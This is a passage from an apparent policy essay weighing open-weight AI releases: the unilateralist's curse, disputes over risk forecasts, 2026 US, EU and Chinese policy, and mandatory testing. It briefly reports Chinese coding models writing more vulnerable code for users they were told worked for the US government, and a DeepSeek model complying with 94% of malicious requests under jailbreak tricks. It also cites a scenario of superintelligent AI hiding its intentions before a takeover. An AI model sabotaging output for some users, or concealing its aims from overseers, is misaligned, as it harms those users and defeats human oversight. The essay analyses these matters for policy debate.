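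Waiting has value only if the developer learns enough to change the decision. If the three months of testing revealed nothing, the developer would lose a quarter of the expected gain, or $2.5 billion. Some evidence may be impossible to get before release, because it depends on what thousands of outsiders do with the weights.

Commey accounts for irreversibility differently, by subtracting from every open release a one-time cost for harm that persists because nobody can recall the copies. With such a cost, *T* can change the verdict. If the cost were $20 billion, a release that gained $90 billion a year would be worthwhile only if it brought the model forward by more than about 2.7 months. A short lag between open and closed models would then count against release, since the gains would have little time to cover the cost.

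### The unilateralist's curse

The formula describes one developer, but several may be able to publish similar models. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgment, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

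Suppose a release would be harmful and each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten developers and a 10% chance of error each, this probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the release would cause a $200 billion loss, the expected loss rises from $20 billion with one developer to $130 billion with ten.

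This can happen even if none of them is selfish or reckless. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, everyone wants the common good and nobody is biased toward acting. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each person has a 16% chance of thinking it is positive. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

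The curse is particularly relevant to open weights because one release can undo everyone else's restraint. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that when several developers have models with similar capabilities, malicious users can choose the one that a single developer has released without restrictions. The curse is worse because a release can't be reversed, so the other developers can't correct the mistake.

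Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position share their evidence, allow for the curse in their own estimates, or defer to a group decision. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but one of four people who could each act should go ahead only if the estimate exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of the error. A majority vote reduces the risk of a mistaken release even more. If ten developers voted and each had an independent 10% chance of error, six or more would wrongly favor the release only about once in 7,000 cases.

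Real developers' mistakes are not independent, because they read the same research and use similar tests. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release would stay at 10% however many developers there were, and voting would not reduce it. The true figure for ten developers is probably between 10% and 65%. Developers also have commercial motives, which the 10% leaves out. A company that profits from a widely used open model may publish it even when it estimates that the total effect is negative, and a company that sells access may withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

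The same arithmetic can also count against caution. If a release needed approval from ten agencies and each had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, they would block a good release 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. Requiring unanimous approval leads to too few releases instead of too many.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a further objection, that unilateral action has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of conformity might not have improved history. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly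 that the curse usefully offset this pressure. AI companies compete to publish and win praise for it, so they probably have less of this pressure to offset. The objection is more convincing where a few closed developers would otherwise control what everyone may use.

### Whether invented probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's guess doesn't provide one. Their example is limits on open releases, which would require users and companies to give up real benefits because of a speculative risk.

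They consider three ways to support a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no past event is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but no comparable theory predicts how AI and governments will behave. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times a low estimate among superforecasters.

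A good record on other questions doesn't show whose judgment to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give a probability below 1%. They calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster. Yet for a possible loss of $10 trillion, the difference between a probability of 1% and one of 0.01% determines whether the release is worthwhile.

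They also object to multiplying such guesses by huge losses. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, a tiny probability can justify nearly any restriction, much as Pascal argued that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile. The 0.000125% break-even figure for extinction illustrates the problem, because nobody can tell whether the true risk is above or below it. They add in *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost through restriction either, and that a restriction might increase the risk it was meant to reduce. In the formula, *b* is therefore uncertain too, and even the sign of *h* − *g* is in doubt.

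Commey's more detailed calculation doesn't remove the difficulty. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%, a private period for defenders in 31%, closed access in 18% and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. The share for closed access rose to 32% with a wider range of assumptions and fell to 8% with a narrower one. The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the chances that each policy is right.

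The main reply is that a government relies on a probability even if it doesn't state one, because permitting or forbidding a release means acting as if the benefits do or don't outweigh the risk. With *b* at $100 billion and *L* at $10 trillion, permitting the release makes sense only if *h* − *g* is below 1%. Stating this threshold lets critics challenge the assumption directly. It also makes the forecaster's task easier, since they only have to judge whether *h* − *g* is above or below 1%, not whether it is 0.03% or 0.3%.

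*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let others check who has predicted AI progress well. The author wants policymakers to use these probabilities alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. A reader replied beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident in their claim that restrictions are likely to increase it.

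Forecasters do revise some of the relevant probabilities in response to evidence. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters about the risk of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028, before and after they learned the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved closer together. Forecasters also said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. These changes don't prove that the forecasts are accurate, and the forecasters may have converged partly because they saw one another's answers. But a government can update such estimates when new trials appear.

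The objection is therefore stronger for loss of control than for biology or cyberattacks, where trials, incidents and near misses provide some data. It is a good reason not to use a formula to decide on extinction risks, but a weaker reason to ignore a break-even figure for a particular model with tested abilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whether or not their assumptions about AI are correct. Better incident reporting and more support for defenders meet that standard. They list open release among the measures that don't, because these help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course is harder once weights are public.

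## Which policies each view supports

In July 2026, American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and much of the AI industry mobilized against the restrictions. Almost nobody publicly called for a ban on all open-weight models. The main dispute was over whether governments should test the most capable models before release and be able to block the dangerous ones.

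### From a possible ban to an exemption

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 set off the dispute. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes reports that the Trump administration was discussing with a small group of advisers a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect America's lead. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and the same week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions against Chinese companies that did this. China threatened reprisals (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*).

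The industry letter of July 24 responded to these reports, although it doesn't name China. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* says the letter began with 25 signatories and passed 200 within days. Google and OpenAI held back at first but joined over the weekend. The signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared data sets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted the government to distinguish ordinary distillation, which developers use to improve their own models, from unlawful copying.

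Dario Amodei published Anthropic's position on July 27. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the models have open weights, since a government could train one in secret for its army. Misuse and misalignment are his secondary concerns. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and proposed chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

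In early August, the White House settled on a voluntary review of advanced models before release. People familiar with the plan told CNN that it covers only the most powerful closed models and, at least for now, exempts open models, including Chinese ones. Officials also said that no order banning Chinese models was in the works, although open models had faced a possible ban about three weeks earlier.

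The exemption gives developers an odd incentive to publish their models' weights, because doing so lets them avoid the review. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any reason to supervise the safety of closed models applies to open ones too. It also calls the review voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses could face export controls.

### Commercial interests

Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the campaign for the letter. Forlini points out that large closed developers are designing their own chips, so users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Open models give Replit, a coding platform that builds on other companies' models, cheaper models and more control over them.

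OpenAI's and Google's positions are harder to explain, because both companies sell closed models and a ban would remove cheap competitors. Forlini suggests that after the restrictions on GPT-5.6, OpenAI may have been more worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer than about competition.

Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. The measures he supports would also help Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese rivals to train models or copy Claude. His opposition to the ban therefore doesn't show that he is setting aside his company's interests, though his reasons could still be right.

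### What Congress has done

Some members of Congress want to promote American open models. In early September, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would encourage people to adopt these models and would publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill's supporters of a double standard because the bill's regular risk announcements would cover only models from "foreign adversaries". According to the article, the bill warns users about these models but doesn't forbid them.

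A November report from Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee goes further. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, describes its main proposal, a national program that would give American open-weight developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, government customers and a lawful way to train on the outputs of American frontier models. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to oppose that last provision fiercely. He supports the program but finds the report vague about security, since it warns of growing risks that ordinary tests might not detect.

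Other members want the federal government to have the power to stop dangerous models of any kind. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. By December 4 there were three detailed proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

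| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Testing, but no binding federal safety standards |

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but a Republican president can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for agreement between the parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

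### A ban on using Chinese models

The president could try to ban American companies from using or hosting Chinese open models. Cloud providers would have to remove them, and large companies would probably comply.

One argument for this is about trade. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) explains that, under trade law, a state-backed rival is dumping when it sells below cost to damage another country's industry. Bessent's statement that "open source is not open season on American IP" combines this complaint with one about theft.

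The other argument is about security. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American models. In June 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. However, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the 2025 evaluation, so open weights don't explain the weakness of DeepSeek's models. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden flaw in a model. These findings are a stronger argument for keeping some models out of government networks and power stations than for a nationwide ban.

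Amodei objects that a ban on business use would miss the people who would misuse the models, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would also be expensive, since Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies use them as a service. People around the world will also adopt the best models wherever they come from, according to a Brookings article, so Chinese developers would keep most of their foreign users. The best arguments for a ban concern trade and national rivalry, and none of the three views of AI risk gives much reason to support one.

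### Mandatory testing of capable models

Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would test every sufficiently capable model before its release to see whether it is misaligned or can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, also called for mandatory testing in July. Moderates have the most reason to support mandatory testing because they already put testing first.

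Evaluators can test a copy of an open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If they test only the version a developer plans to publish, there is a good and common objection that the tests are pointless, because users can remove the safeguards within minutes.

The more serious disagreement is about what happens when a model fails. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls Amodei's position ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A rule that blocked all such models could in effect ban strong open models. The result would depend on where regulators set the limit and whether they counted only what a new model adds to what attackers can already do with existing ones.

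Skeptics object to giving the government this veto at all. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that Americans should not need federal permission to publish weights, and that developers should not face indefinite liability for what strangers later build with them. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If that liability covered modified copies, an open-weight developer would be responsible for systems it could not monitor or shut down.

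### Release in tiers

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) suggests that government AI safety institutes define the risk limits for the tiered release proposed in *Beyond the Binary* and publish their test methods. Most models could remain open. The developer could release a more dangerous model with clear scientific value only to researchers whose identity and security it had checked, as medical databases such as UK Biobank already do with their data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

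The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped write, similarly uses three zones. If even maliciously modified versions of a model would pose an acceptable risk, the model is in the green zone and its developer can publish it. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, and in the red zone it suspends the release. The limits also depend on how well society could absorb the harm, so better defenses would let developers release more models. But published weights reach every country at once, including those least prepared for the harm.

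The middle tiers are hard to maintain. Every researcher who downloads the weights has to keep them private, and when Meta tried this in 2023, the weights leaked within a week. Sandboxes avoid that problem but give researchers less freedom. CFG also accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

Tiers also achieve little if developers apply them differently. CFG contrasts Anthropic, which warned that its closed Opus 4 might help with weapons, with DeepSeek, which openly released a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those scores don't show that DeepSeek's model was equally dangerous, but there was no shared standard for judging whether it was.

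People with the high-risk view would find the framework's three zones incomplete. Z.ai and its coauthors leave loss of control out of the risks they attribute to openness because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Someone who expects the first loss of control to be irreversible would not want to wait for that evidence.

### Scheduled releases in return for antitrust protection

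The leading American developers want to share information about security threats and the distillation of their models, but competition law can make this risky. They are asking Congress for a safe harbor that would protect them from penalties for sharing it. The Manhattan Institute supports the safe harbor on the condition that companies using it publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

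This would give businesses a steady supply of American open models. It should appeal to skeptics who want competition, and moderates may like the evaluations. The House committees' program has a similar aim but would help willing open-weight developers instead of bargaining with closed ones.

The main difficulty with publishing closed models after a delay is timing. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on general measures, so a model published a year after it first went on sale would be about eight months behind the best open ones. To compete with Chinese models, a company would have to publish within roughly four months, when the model would still be valuable and defenders would have had little time to prepare. The Manhattan Institute concedes that few models would be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and no threat to their developers' intellectual property.

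### Chip controls

Chip controls restrict the computing power available for training, whatever the developer plans to do with the weights. Much of the high-risk camp supports them, as does Amodei, who considers them the most direct way to slow authoritarian governments. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), House leaders of both parties back adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them to Chinese users.

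The US government has already begun to restrict the renting of advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule of November 16 that applies worldwide. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

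The evidence on whether such controls work is mixed. ChinaTalk (2026) considers Chinese developers short of computing power compared with American ones, and cites Epoch AI's estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones, which Amodei attributes partly to distillation. Enforcement has also been uneven. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then.

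An article in Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when developers worldwide can adapt published models. The controls also don't restrict American open-weight releases. They can therefore slow the supply of stronger Chinese models, but they are a poor way to stop criminals from using current models.

### Spending on resilience

Skeptics put resilience first. Frank, for example, favors controls on biological materials, and the Washington Examiner article proposes public funding for independent cybersecurity research and a duty to disclose serious security incidents. CFG also wants to prepare society, but it would restrict the riskiest models as well.

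The main objection to resilience is that it can't replace the other measures. A government can also announce a resilience program but not fund it for long enough, and voters rarely notice the attacks it prevents.

### How the European Union treats open models

The EU's AI Act covers open and closed general-purpose models but excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design under a free license. The exemption ends if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

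The largest Chinese open models used about twice that amount of computing, so they would be above the threshold. The law applies to foreign developers who offer their models in the EU, but fines are a weaker threat to a company with little business there.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code accounts for developers' difficulty in monitoring open models after release, and emphasizes safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users. The French developer Mistral has reportedly committed to it. CFG wants European regulators to avoid scrutinizing closed models rigorously while giving equally capable open ones very little scrutiny. The White House review has this imbalance because it leaves out open models.

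### China's draft export rules

On October 16, 2026, China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. A company would need a license to export the core technology of a large model that meets any of three conditions:

- The developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in an area such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

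Core technology includes the weights, the source code and the model's design. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by October 20, but that four, including Kimi K3, had reached the size threshold. Developers could avoid the size threshold by building slightly smaller models. The ranking condition is much harder to predict, because the draft doesn't name a ranking organization and a fairly weak model could qualify by being popular.

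China's draft AI export curbs do not cover technology that is already public, and exports of open-source AI could receive automatic licenses, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through apps and websites. But even an automatic license would give the ministry a record of each release and a procedure it could tighten later.

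Models with strong hacking skills may face stricter treatment. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the proposed export ban on AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure covers technology that generates malicious code. AI that finds software flaws would need a license if it met certain thresholds. Both rules could greatly affect open weights if officials applied them to general models with these skills.

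The consultation closed on November 15, but no final rule followed immediately. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warned companies not to treat the lenient provisions as exemptions before the final list appears. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. However, a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on October 16 and lasts until the new list takes effect. The duty covers licensing weights to users abroad, though Akin considers its exact scope unsettled.

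The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk saw as a reason for companies to publish large models quickly. Moonshot released the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro during the consultation. The timing is consistent with ChinaTalk's reading but doesn't show that the draft prompted the release.

Frank and other defenders of openness argue that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does. That is true of models already published, but the supply of new Chinese models now depends partly on how China's government uses these rules.

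### Waiting for the first disaster

Scott Alexander expects open weights to become unsustainable, but thinks people worried about AI should not campaign against them yet. He argues that the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, even excessively, after they happen, as it did with the September 11 attacks and COVID-19. Campaigning in advance therefore uses up a great deal of political influence, and is worthwhile only if it would be too late to act after the first disaster.

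He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking doesn't meet it. Criminals might cause billions of dollars of damage with open models, but he expects governments to panic and ban the models long before society collapses. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, with less confidence. He also thinks an early fight would fail and create enemies, because supporters of open weights are numerous and convinced they are right.

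Alexander also favors waiting because open weights might keep people from depending on a few companies, and he would like to give supporters of open weights a chance to prove him wrong. He still accepts policies that are good for other reasons and happen to restrict open models, as long as the policies' supporters admit that effect.

A ban after the first disaster would leave earlier releases in circulation, including any that people had not yet learned to misuse. Waiting for a disaster before banning releases is reasonable if those models can cause only limited further harm. It is much riskier if the first disaster is a cyberattack and someone has already published a model that can help make a pandemic virus.

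Fast progress makes delay after the disaster more harmful. If a law took 18 months to come into force and the length of tasks open models can complete kept doubling every 3.9 months, as Mozilla estimates, the models could complete tasks about 25 times as long when the law took effect. Governments can act faster than that, as the United States did with its order on Fable 5, but that order worked because Anthropic could switch the model off.

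Events in 2026 partly tested Alexander's prediction. After a summer of incidents, members of Congress proposed their strongest AI bills so far, which fits his theory. But many people took the Hugging Face breach as an argument for open models, because the company had needed one to investigate. Even after the DeepSeek campaign in October, the House committees' report recommended building American open models. These attacks were much smaller than the disasters Alexander has in mind, so a larger one could still lead to a ban. But the reactions suggest that people will interpret a disaster according to the policy they already prefer.

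His case is therefore fairly strong for ordinary cybercrime and weak for biological weapons. People with the high-risk view can accept his advice on hacking and still want limits on training before anyone builds a superintelligent system.

### Overlaps, foreign developers and existing copies

Each policy affects a different group of models.

| Policy | New American open models | New Chinese open models | Copies already downloaded |
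|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on using Chinese models | No direct effect | Removes them from law-abiding American companies | The same; criminals keep theirs |
| Mandatory testing under US law | Can block release | Can keep untested ones off American hosts | No effect on private copies |
| Tiered release | Works if developers follow it | Works if developers follow it | No effect |
| Scheduled American releases | Increases their number | May win over some of their users | No effect |
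| Chip controls on China | No direct effect | Slow the training of stronger ones | Little effect |
| Chinese export licenses | No effect | Could block release | No effect |
| Resilience spending | Reduces harm | Reduces harm | Reduces harm |

Resilience is the only policy in the table that reduces harm from all three groups, which helps explain why people with different views support it. Incident reporting also has broad support, since both sides need to know what goes wrong. Amodei thinks there is nearly a consensus for mandatory testing of the most capable models too. That is probably too optimistic, because someone can welcome test results without wanting the government to use them to block a release.

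An American testing law would have some influence abroad. Chinese developers want to sell through American cloud services, and Z.ai already offers its models through Amazon's cloud service. Congress could require those services and American download sites such as Hugging Face to accept only tested models. But a Chinese company could still publish the weights on a site in another country, and an attacker would only need to download them once.

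Amodei therefore says that testing must be global to work, and that the Chinese government must take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because they threaten China too. There are some signs of shared interest. The commerce ministry cited preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control as reasons for its draft rules, and Z.ai has helped write a framework based on tested risk. If the ministry made a safety test a condition of an export license, it could bind Chinese developers in a way that American law can't, though other governments would still have to trust the results.

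A testing law cannot affect copies of a model that people already have, so delay makes it less effective. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would permit emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. If it became law in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, and developers could publish many more models before then.
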